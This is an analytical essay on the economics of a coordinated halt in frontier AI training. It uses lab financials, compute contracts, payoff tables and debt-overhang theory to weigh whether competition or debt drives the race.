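Much of the reasoning behind the joint-halt argument comes from online discussions of whether labs can ever make money. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, found it hard to imagine labs becoming profitable by cutting spending, because a lab can hardly stay competitive without pushing the frontier. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that labs would become profitable as soon as they stopped growing. In the commenter's view, a lab that expects far more business next year buys enough research compute to match that business, but has only this year's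 revenue to pay for it.

For example, a hypothetical lab has revenue of 60 and pays 24 for serving compute, 40 for research compute and 8 for staff, so it loses 12. Research compute of 40 makes sense if the lab expects to need 40 of serving compute next year. If it expected to need only 24 again and cut research compute to 24, its costs would fall to 56. It would make a profit of 4 and still be training new models.

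The commenter added that a lab can move chips from research to serving within weeks or months if there is enough demand. In the example, each unit of serving compute brings in 2.5 of revenue, so moving 4.8 of the 40 units of research compute to serving raises revenue by 12, which ends the loss and leaves the lab with 88 percent of its research compute.

Another commenter made a related point in 2025, in reply to *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay arguing that a crash would weaken the labs. Labs can cut training at short notice, the commenter wrote, whereas data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt cloud companies and make compute cheap, which "might be a wash for AI companies". And if every lab ran out of money at once, none could overtake the rest by continuing to spend.

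Both commenters had a cooling market in mind. Labs could also agree to halt while demand was still rising, when it would be easier to sell the capacity they no longer used for research.

### What a halt does to a lab's accounts

The invented lab's result depends mostly on what happens to its research compute:

| | Revenue | Serving compute | Research compute | Staff | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
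| Still training | 60 | 24 | 40 | 8 | −12 |
| Halt, research compute cancelled | 60 | 24 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Halt, research compute idle but still paid for | 60 | 24 | 40 | 8 | −12 |
| Halt, research compute moved to serving, same prices | 160 | 64 | 0 | 8 | 88 |
| The same, with prices down 55 percent | 72 | 64 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, with prices down 70 percent | 48 | 64 | 0 | 8 | −24 |

The lab would make a profit of 88 only if customers bought nearly 2.7 times as much as before, from the same model and at the same price. A profit of 28 would require much less from customers, but suppliers would have to let the lab out of its contracts.

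A real lab could probably cancel some of its research compute, but not all of it. The invented lab has to cancel 12 of its 40, or 30 percent, to break even. Anthropic happens to be able to cancel the same share of seven large contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put these contracts at $630 billion and found that 70 percent of their value was non-cancellable.

The table also covers only one year, but labs have signed contracts for capacity that keeps growing. If the invented lab's contracts double its compute the following year, from 64 to 128, and it can neither cancel nor use the addition, its loss rises from 12 to 76. The commenter who blamed losses on growth thought that labs might need two years' notice to cancel excess construction cheaply, and one year to postpone it at a manageable cost. Both would still require flexible contracts, which pass the losses on to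 suppliers. A sudden halt could therefore be ruinous, though one planned two years ahead could be fairly cheap.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances

Anthropic came close to breaking even in 2026 while still paying for research. The following figures, in billions of dollars, come mostly from its filings, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic* and by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*:

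| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 19% |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff and some charitable contributions.

In May 2026 the same commenter guessed that Anthropic was profitable only by accident, because it couldn't find enough compute to spend its revenue on, and that it would lose money again once it could. That is roughly what happened. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) dates the company's first operating profit to the second quarter. In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes to the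 compute purchase. But Sacra also lists about $2 billion of charges for matching donations in that quarter. Without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so compute was only part of the reason for the loss.

Accounts differ on when Anthropic began to take in more cash than it spent. Another participant in the May discussion said the labs were still cash-flow negative and expected them to remain so for at least a few more months. According to Nolan, however, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the six months through June, its first positive result. That total doesn't show which quarter the change came in. Sacra's nine-month figure of $6.6 billion implies another $2.7 billion in the third quarter, even though Anthropic reported an operating loss. This is possible because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, don't use cash.

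Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other uses. If a halt had let Anthropic avoid that $6.5 billion without losing any sales, its operating loss of $693 million would have become a profit of nearly $6 billion. The actual saving would have been smaller because Anthropic had already committed to pay for much of the capacity.

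OpenAI would have needed to save far more. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. Costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and a halt would have had to cut more than half of them to end the loss. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), notes that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares and is not the same as cash spent. Relative to revenue, the loss had fallen from about $1.50 for each dollar earned to $1.09.

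The amount OpenAI could save in a halt also depends heavily on one supplier, Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. If Microsoft had refused to release OpenAI from its contracts, a halt would have saved OpenAI much less.

The two labs may also have different margins on serving customers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, put Anthropic's margin at 80 percent before the cost of training models. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gave a worked example in which OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on compute to serve customers, a margin of about 30 percent before marketing and other costs. These figures cover different periods, and OpenAI's margin may have improved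 since.

A joint halt could preserve the ranking of the models and still bankrupt a lab that pays more than its rivals for serving compute. Suppose two labs each have revenue of 60, pay 8 for staff and have cancelled their research compute. One pays 24 for serving compute and the other pays 42. If prices fall by 20 percent and sales volumes don't change, each lab's revenue drops to 48. The first lab then makes a profit of 16, and the second loses 2.

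### If every lab sells its spare capacity

Moving research compute to serving customers works best for a lab that does it alone. If every lab did so, they would have nearly 2.7 times as much capacity to sell, and prices would fall. If prices fell by 55 percent, the hypothetical lab would only just cover its costs. If they fell by more than 62.5 percent, its revenue would drop below 60, and it would have been better off if every lab had left their research chips idle.

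How far prices would fall depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which use rises for each 1 percent cut in price. If the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total however cheap AI becomes, so the invented lab's revenue stays at 60 and the lab loses 12, as it would if the chips were idle. If the elasticity is 2, prices fall by 39 percent, revenue rises to 98 and the lab makes a profit of 26. The lab breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.23.

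There is little good evidence on what the elasticity would be during a halt. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. But new customers and improved models contributed to that growth, and a halt would rule out improved models.

*Unit economics vs the singularity* predicts that if progress slows, labs may compete on price instead of capability. Makers of business software typically keep 20 to 30 percent of their revenue as operating profit because their customers find it hard to leave, but customers of AI labs can switch more easily. Labs might try to keep prices up by agreeing to hold capacity back, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

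A halt would at least remove one common reason for customers to switch labs. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. But labs would still compete through the products they build around their models. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same business.

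Abramovitch suggests that labs could also use the capacity to run their best models privately and make money from them directly, for example by trading in financial markets, where firms earn about $200 billion a year. But Abramovitch argues that a trading advantage loses value as more firms acquire it. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a trader earns $1 million a year from a 1 percent price gap between two exchanges. When a rival finds the same gap, competition narrows it to half a percent, leaving the two only $500,000 to share. Labs that stopped together would have models of similar ability, so they might well compete away much of this income too.

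### Open-weight models would keep improving

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. They can improve it by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs, and Abramovitch estimates that this lets them catch up with the frontier in 6 to 12 months. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes the usual conclusion that labs have to keep releasing better models, because free ones will otherwise offer the same abilities much more cheaply.

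Customers already have such alternatives. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in July 2026, and Sacra reports that American companies run it for customers who don't want to send their data abroad. The coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. Companies that run these models don't have to recover the cost of training them, so they can charge less than a frontier lab.

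This would limit how long a halt stayed profitable. If the invented lab had cancelled all its research compute, a 47 percent fall in prices would eliminate its profit of 28 a year. If open-weight models caught up after nine months and prices then fell that far, the lab would have made a total profit of about 21.

However, distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so if the frontier stopped moving, copying alone would not take open-weight models far beyond it. To get ahead, their developers would have to do their own frontier research. If Moonshot joined the halt, the frontier labs would lose much of their lead but would not fall behind, whereas if it stayed out, it could do that research and eventually overtake them all.

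### A glut of chips

If labs stopped buying compute for research and customers didn't want the extra capacity, chip owners would have to find other tenants and would accept very low rents. Suppose an owner needs $2 an hour to break even on a chip, including 40 cents for power and upkeep. Once the owner has bought the chip, renting it out at 50 cents is still better than leaving it idle. Rents could therefore fall by 75 percent before many owners switched off their chips.

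Cheaper compute doesn't help a lab whose five-year contract keeps it paying the old price. If rents fell by 75 percent, a new company could pay 6 for serving capacity that costs the invented lab 24, and it could make money at prices that would ruin the lab. So the 2025 comment that a slowdown might neither help nor hurt AI companies overall seems too optimistic for labs with long, firm contracts, though it could be right for those that rent by the month.

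Some cloud companies, particularly neoclouds, would be unable to repay their loans, and whoever bought their chips cheaply could rent them out for even less. Labs could also lose sales, because Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 2025 commenter expected the technology giants to survive a slowdown and thought labs had more to fear from losing the giants' support. The essayist expected one leading lab's failure to make people drop their commitments throughout the industry, and saw such a crash as a chance to restrict the labs.

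A glut of chips would also affect whether the halt lasted. The essay's author worried that researchers would use the cheap chips, which last three years or more, to look for methods that need less compute and data. Training a new frontier model would then cost less, making the halt less stable. Another participant described a loop that would make the halt more stable. When models stop improving, investors stop funding labs, which then cut costs and make even less progress. After a few years, a lab might have neither the money nor the staff to restart, and a halt that began as a neutral equilibrium would have become a stable one.

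### Share prices that assume growth

Investors in labs have paid for growth that a halt might not deliver. Suppose Anthropic had halted in the third quarter of 2026 and could have cancelled its research compute for free. If its serving margin had stayed at 80 percent and its other costs had not changed, it would have made an adjusted profit of about $9 billion that quarter, or $36 billion a year before tax. At 20 times that annual profit, the company would be worth $720 billion, less than half the $1.5 trillion that Sacra gives as its 2026 valuation.

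Shareholders cannot demand their money back, and at Anthropic they could not easily vote to restart training. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, which fits the joint-halt argument.

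A lower share price would still matter, because Anthropic may need to sell new shares to pay for its compute. If it halted and its share price fell by half, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Its staff, who receive part of their pay in shares, might leave. Other labs would have similar trouble in a joint halt, so Anthropic might not lose ground to them. But it would still owe its suppliers the same amount, even if its rivals had also lost value.

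### Financial relief as a motive

In September, after several appeals to moderate frontier development, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on labs. Labs had to pay for successive rounds of research while also finding capacity for a fast-growing number of customers. A slowdown could ease both problems, because chips no longer needed for research could serve those customers. But Hsiao added that public evidence did not show that cost pressure had motivated the appeals.

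The labs' accounts don't settle the matter either. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so it had a lot to gain from lower research costs. Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash at the time, so it needed savings less urgently, although its bills were due to rise steeply. An industry-wide slowdown would also have saved money for labs that opposed it, so the savings alone can't explain why anyone called for one.

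## The argument that competition for customers matters more than debt

A lab with no debt might still be unable to stop. If its customers can switch within weeks to a rival that is still improving its models, the lab has to keep training or lose those customers. People who hold this view, the rivalry account, accept that labs owe a great deal of money but think they would behave in much the same way if they owed nothing.

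People who think competition for customers matters more than debt believe that customers switch easily, and that once several companies offer equally good models, a model sells for little more than it costs to run. They also point out that some rivals, above all Google, earn large profits from other businesses and could keep training models even if all lending for AI stopped.

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* illustrates the idea with an imaginary owner who is certain that AI will transform the world and controls the only AI company. This owner would build slowly, wait for some revenue, check how the cooling systems perform, and avoid commitments years ahead because data centers will have to change as models do. Real companies build faster because their competitors do. When Microsoft spends more, Amazon and Google have a reason to follow, and each can tell itself that it has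 plenty of money. Smaller companies hurry even more because they fear that the land and power will soon be gone.

The essay is about data centers and dates from an earlier, smaller stage of the buildout, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone borrowing. Still, even large profits can fund only so much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, so nervous investors might slow even Google down.

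### How the labs explain their own haste

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories expect AI development to accelerate when AI takes over AI research, and they wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not mention debt, lenders or compute contracts.

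They also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that experts saw a practical reason for going to the government. A company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, but a government could check that every company was slowing and hold them to the same rules.

In an early count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. The Google employees are the most interesting here because they described the same pressure even though their company depends least on borrowed money. But they signed as individuals, and they endorsed a request to the government, not a study of why labs race.

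The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who dismissed the request: "It is their company. They could just stop." Legally he has a point, at least about Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explains in its S-1 that it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. The signatories answer that a lab stopping alone would lose its position without stopping frontier development. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

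Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. A simpler reason not to read too much into the letter's omission of debt is that executives would much rather blame competition than debt, since admitting that a company can't afford to slow down would alarm its lenders and regulators.

Labs also compete over more than customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes commercial, strategic and technological defeat as the risks of slowing alone, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American labs. A lab's leaders might continue because they fear that someone less careful will build very powerful AI first, even if they expected to keep every customer. The letter is therefore decent evidence that labs watch each other, but weaker evidence that they mainly watch sales.

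In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic raised $30 billion that month by selling equity rather than borrowing. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped too.

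Anthropic's policy now allows the company to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. If a decision relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it whatever others do, but will adopt the rest of the proposed pacing only if the whole industry does. In his view, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to automate AI research, and he reports that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A week later, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo.

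If AI research were automated, a lab that stopped alone would fall much further behind, because each model would help build the next one faster. If two labs start level and one stops while the other improves by 10 points every quarter, the second lab is 40 points ahead after a year. If its improvement instead starts at 10 points and grows by 50% each quarter, it is about 81 points ahead.

A registration statement is an unreliable guide to a company's real beliefs. Its lawyers want to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, its executives want to sell shares, and discussing automated research serves both purposes. But Anthropic said similar things in June, before it published the filing.

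### A payoff table for two labs

Suppose that two labs each decide whether to continue frontier training or stop. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for Lab A and then for Lab B:

| | Lab B continues | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A continues** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Lab A stops** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If Lab B stops, Lab A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. Lab A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does Lab B. They therefore end up with 2 each, though each would get 3 if both stopped.

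Whether a joint halt would last depends on the payoff of 4 that a lab gets from training while the other doesn't. If that payoff drops to 3, a lab gains nothing by restarting alone, and the halt becomes a neutral equilibrium. If it drops to 2.5, a lab loses by restarting alone, and the halt becomes stable. The payoff could fall that low if customers were content with existing models and wouldn't pay enough for a better one to cover its training cost.

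When continuing alone is worth 2.5, a halt would be stable, but two labs that are already racing won't start one by themselves, because each gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping while the other is still training. Suppose Lab A thinks that Lab B will stop with probability p. Stopping is then worth 3p to Lab A on average, and continuing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Stopping is better only if Lab A is more than 80 percent sure that Lab B will stop.

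Now let d be the cost that debt imposes on a lab whose growth ends. It might include rent on idle chips and higher interest on new loans. Lab A's payoffs become:

| | Lab B continues | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A continues** | 2 | 4 |
| **Lab A stops** | −d | 3 − d |

Lab A would do better to continue even without debt. Debt, represented by a positive d, makes stopping still less attractive, so it doesn't change what a lab acting alone does. If the numbers are roughly right, forgiving every loan in the industry would not change the race.

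Debt matters much more if the labs can make a binding agreement. Each lab then compares 3 − d from a joint halt with 2 from racing. Once d is above 1, the halt is worse, and labs would oppose a treaty that they would have welcomed without debt. An agreement that nobody enforces is more fragile still:

| Payoff from continuing alone | A lab breaks an unenforced halt if | Both labs prefer racing to a binding halt if |
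|---|---|---|
| 4 | d is above −1 | d is above 1 |
| 3 | d is above 0 | d is above 1 |
| 2.5 | d is above 0.5 | d is above 1 |

In the neutral case, any positive d is enough to make a lab restart.

A negative d means stopping brings financial relief, as the joint-halt account suggests it might. In the original game, relief worth more than 1 would make a joint halt stable. Relief worth more than 2 would lead a lab to stop even if its rival kept going.

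### Cheating, and labs with unequal debts

The table's payoffs assume the decision is final, but a lab that secretly restarted would get its 4 only until the other lab found out and restarted too. Suppose the payoffs are for one quarter and the labs agree to stop for eight. A lab that keeps the agreement gets 8 × 3 = 24. A lab that cheats from the start and goes undetected for four quarters gets 4 × 4 = 16, then 4 × 2 = 8 while both race, also for a total of 24. A lab gains by cheating only if detection takes longer than four quarters, which is one reason the letter's signatories want technical tools for pacing as well as promises.

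If d is 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth only 8 × 2.5 = 20, which a lab can match by cheating undetected for two quarters. A debt too small to make labs reject a binding halt could therefore still halve the time inspectors have to catch a lab cheating. Automated research could also halve that time. If it raised the payoff from continuing alone to 6, a lab without debt would break even after two quarters of undetected cheating.

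Labs with different debts would disagree about whether to halt. If a halt costs one lab 1.5 and costs its profitable rival nothing, the indebted lab gets 1.5 from the halt and prefers racing, while its rival gets 3. The rival could pay the indebted lab between 0.5 and 1 to take part, leaving both better off. But antitrust authorities look for payments between competitors for holding back. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing. If a government could persuade suppliers to postpone payments or take back capacity, that would be a less risky way to lower d.

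### How large d might be

Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The finance chief would work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash and its staff's pay. Anyone estimating d would have to answer the same questions, though Sharma's exercise covers a delayed launch, not a full halt.

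According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Its compute and lease bills for the following year averaged about $17 billion per 90 days. Even with no revenue, it could have paid 90 days of those bills and had $129 billion left, so, roughly estimated, d was small for a halt of that length. It would be much larger for a halt that lasted into 2028, because Anthropic's contracts would have grown and its savings would have shrunk.

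The labs' public positions also suggest that their leaders don't think debt would make a joint slowdown ruinous, since leaders who thought so would have had good reason to resist the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry must improve models' capabilities more slowly, and blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Amodei returned to the idea in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent fully automated self-improvement, as described in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

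This is weak evidence against a large d. A lab risks little by supporting a slowdown before anyone has agreed to one. Amodei also promised that progress would "still seem fast," so he may be picturing a slowdown in which revenue keeps growing and d is small. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and a leading lab has more to gain from freezing everyone's position than a symmetrical table shows.

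### How easily customers switch

The 0 that a lab gets for stopping alone is based on the assumption that its customers will leave, which they can do. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can spend less without canceling anything. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells rival models through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. A company that buys Anthropic's models there can try another lab's without finding a new supplier.

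The US Department of War showed how fast a large organization can switch AI models when it has to. In June 2026, about three months after expelling Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune reported. But it switched for political reasons, and staff under orders will complete a tedious migration that they might never attempt for a slightly better model.

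Large customers have the most to gain from shopping around. Switching models takes a company roughly the same engineering time however much it saves, so the work is easier to justify for a customer that spends $10 million a year and would save $1 million of it with a model 10 percent cheaper. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 250 customers spending more than $10 million a year and more than 1,900 spending above $1 million, according to Rijo. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks the company still has to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that leaving becomes almost impossible. A pause in training would be much less dangerous for Anthropic if it had already done so.

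Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in the filing, which seems to point the other way. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. So these customers were spending about nine dollars for every dollar they had spent a year earlier.

That shows enormous growth in use, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. A company that spent $1 million on Anthropic's models last year and nothing on OpenAI's might spend $9 million on each this year. Anthropic would record 900 percent retention for that customer, even though its share of the customer's spending had halved. The average could also be 900 percent even if customers who accounted for a fifth of last year's revenue had all left, as long as the rest spent a little over eleven times as much as before.

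The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic's models went through what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in practical quality compared with its rivals' models. He writes that people disliked several of its Opus models, that its Fable model had data retention issues, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Customers appear to have noticed the difference in quality and responded within months.

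OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly half in that quarter, from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore took about 63 percent of the two labs' combined revenue in both quarters. The companies may count revenue differently, so the fact that this share held steady matters more than its size. A few months of disappointing models seem to have stopped Anthropic from pulling further ahead, but its existing business did not move to OpenAI. The quarter is also hard to interpret because the US government had suspended Anthropic's newest models for several weeks, and some people think business is always slower in summer.

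In the spring, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled and passed OpenAI's, yet OpenAI's revenue doesn't appear to have fallen. Most of Anthropic's gain probably came from new spending rather than from customers switching from OpenAI. When a market grows this fast, a lab can lose most of its share even if it keeps all its customers.

### What an overtaken model is worth

The rivalry account also depends on prices falling once a model no longer stands out. Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter of 2026, which Nolan connects with rivals slashing their own prices, cost it $600 million, only 3 to 4 percent of its sales.

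But Anthropic was selling models at or near the frontier, and it kept replacing them. Its average price is therefore weak evidence of what customers would pay for the same models a year after a rival released better ones. By then, open-weight models might also match them. If a lab spends 20 cents to do work it sells for a dollar, and a company running an open-weight model at similar cost offers the same work for 25 cents, the lab can match that price, but its margin drops from 80 cents to 5.

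How soon open-weight models overtake a lab that stops depends on whether other frontier labs keep improving their models. Suppose two labs are both at 100 on some scale of ability and improve by 10 points a quarter, while open-weight models follow nine months behind, at 70. If one lab stops, open-weight developers can keep learning from the other. Their models reach 100 after three quarters and 110 after four, so in less than a year the lab that stopped is behind both its rival and models that anyone can download. If both labs stop, open-weight developers can reach only about 100 by copying.

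Axios reports that open-weight models are closing the gap with frontier models. A smaller gap would make stopping worse for a lab if its competitors continued. It would also reduce the reward for continuing alone, because others would soon sell similar abilities at a fraction of the price.

### Keeping customers without the best model

Some doubt that a lab has to be in front to keep its business, and the case against spending billions on ever more capable models is partly commercial. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race to build them may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's success offers some support, since Axios credits its lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. Amazon earns money from AI customers by selling them other companies' models, even though one analyst described it as losing the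 race among frontier labs.

Mowshowitz thinks labs would benefit from moving people and money from capabilities work into making their models safer and more reliable. If that slowed progress a little, he would expect customers to adopt and buy more AI. A bank that doesn't use AI models on its accounts because they sometimes invent figures might well prefer a more reliable model to a more capable one.

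If a lab that stops while its rival continues keeps enough customers to raise its payoff in the table from 0 to 2.5, stopping beats racing, which is worth only 2. Without debt, one lab would then leave the frontier to the other and live off its existing models. With a d above 0.5, it would keep racing. So debt can influence a lab more when the lab could keep more of its customers without the best model, and it hardly matters when the lab would lose nearly all of them.

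Defenders of the rivalry account can reasonably reply that Anthropic held its position in the third quarter because it was only slightly behind and customers could expect it to catch up, as it always had. A lab that had announced the end of frontier training would fall further behind every quarter, and customers choosing a supplier for the next three years would know it. Mowshowitz's proposal is also much milder than a halt, since labs would keep improving their models, but with more attention to safety.

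Market growth makes the problem worse. Suppose customers spend 100 on AI, 60 of it with one lab. Over two years total spending rises to 500, while the lab's existing customers each spend the same amount with it and it wins no new business. Its share falls from 60 percent to 12 percent, but its revenue is still 60. Like the hypothetical lab in the joint-halt argument, it could make a profit if its suppliers let it cancel its research compute.

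## The argument that debt will force labs to cut frontier research

People who hold the forced-retreat account expect debt to end the race for better models rather than keep it going. They think heavily indebted labs will be unable to pay for frontier training even if they want to continue. Either investors and lenders will refuse to fund another frontier model, or rent and interest will use up the cash that would have paid for one. The labs will then cut research and rely on income from their existing models.

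### Why owners may refuse a good project

Suppose a lab owes 100 and its existing business will bring in 70. It could start a research project that costs its owners 20 and is certain to add 35. The project is worth doing, since it adds 15 more than it costs. But of the 35 it adds, 30 would go to the lenders, who would be repaid 100 instead of 70. The owners would refuse the project because they would spend 20 and get only 5.

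Economists call this debt overhang. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, explained it by comparing a firm's future investments to call options, which give their holder the right to buy something at a set price but no duty to do so. In his simplest case, a firm owns nothing except one opportunity. Next year it can spend I to get an asset worth V(s), where a higher s means that things have turned out better. Without debt, it invests whenever V(s) is greater than I. If it owes P, due after the investment, its owners invest only when V(s) is greater than I + P. The firm's value today is therefore

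value = ∫ [V(s) − I] q(s) ds, for s from s_b up to its highest possible value.

Here q(s) is today's price of a dollar that arrives only if s occurs, and s_b is the point at which V(s) equals I + P. More debt raises s_b, so the firm gives up more investments that would have paid off. Because a firm that promises lenders more also becomes less likely to invest and repay them, Myers concluded that beyond some point, offering a higher interest rate gets the firm a smaller loan.

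The integral looks like the one in Brander and Lewis's model of competing firms, where debt also makes owners ignore bad outcomes. Debt leads owners to spend more in that model because lenders bear the losses, but less in Myers's because lenders take the gains.

Frontier research is far from certain to pay, which weakens the overhang. Suppose the project still costs 20 but adds 105 with probability one third and nothing otherwise, so that it still adds 35 on average. If it succeeds, the lab has 175 and the owners keep 75. That is worth 25 to them on average, so they go ahead. The result again depends on how much the lab owes:

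| Debt | Owners' net gain from the sure project | Owners' average net gain from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | −15 | 5 |
| 120 | −20 | −2 |

The owners refuse the sure project once the debt passes 85, but they accept the risky one until the debt passes 115. Myers himself noted that debt does less damage when a firm's opportunities are riskier than its existing business. An indebted lab might therefore keep frontier research, such as its biggest training run, and cut work with a dependable return, such as making existing models cheaper to serve.

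### Ways around the overhang

Lenders lose from the overhang too, so they have a reason to compromise. If they reduce the debt in the example from 100 to 80, the owners get 25 for the 20 they put in, so they start the sure project, and the lenders get 80 instead of 70. Any reduced debt between 70 and 85 leaves both sides better off. Myers thought such deals were possible but expensive, because managers can win a larger concession by understating what a project is worth, so lenders can't trust their estimate. This would be awkward for a lab, which would have to tell its lenders that the next model was a poor prospect while telling new shareholders the opposite.

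The order in which lenders are repaid also matters, as Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) showed. Suppose a new lender provides the 20. If the old lenders are repaid first, the new one gets back only 5, so it won't lend. If the new lender is repaid first, it gets its 20 back, and the old lenders receive 85 instead of 70. Chip leases have a similar effect, because the company that leases out the chips still owns them and can take them back, whatever the lab owes others.

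Myers also considered a contract that would require the firm to make every worthwhile investment. He thought it hopeless, because lenders could rarely prove that a neglected project had been worth doing. A firm could make a believable promise only by setting the money aside in advance, and it would then have to invest even if the project turned bad. Labs' compute commitments partly resemble this arrangement. They commit a lab years in advance to paying for capacity, whatever happens to its research prospects, though it can use the capacity to serve customers instead.

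The overhang is weakest for money that a lab already has. If the 20 is in the lab's bank account and the owners can't take it out, the lab has 90 without the project and 105 with it. The owners get nothing without the project and 5 with it, so they approve the research. Anthropic was in a better position when it sold about $79 billion of shares in November 2026. The buyers knew of its $900.9 billion of commitments and evidently did not expect its creditors to take most of what the new money would earn.

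### Research on chips a lab already leases

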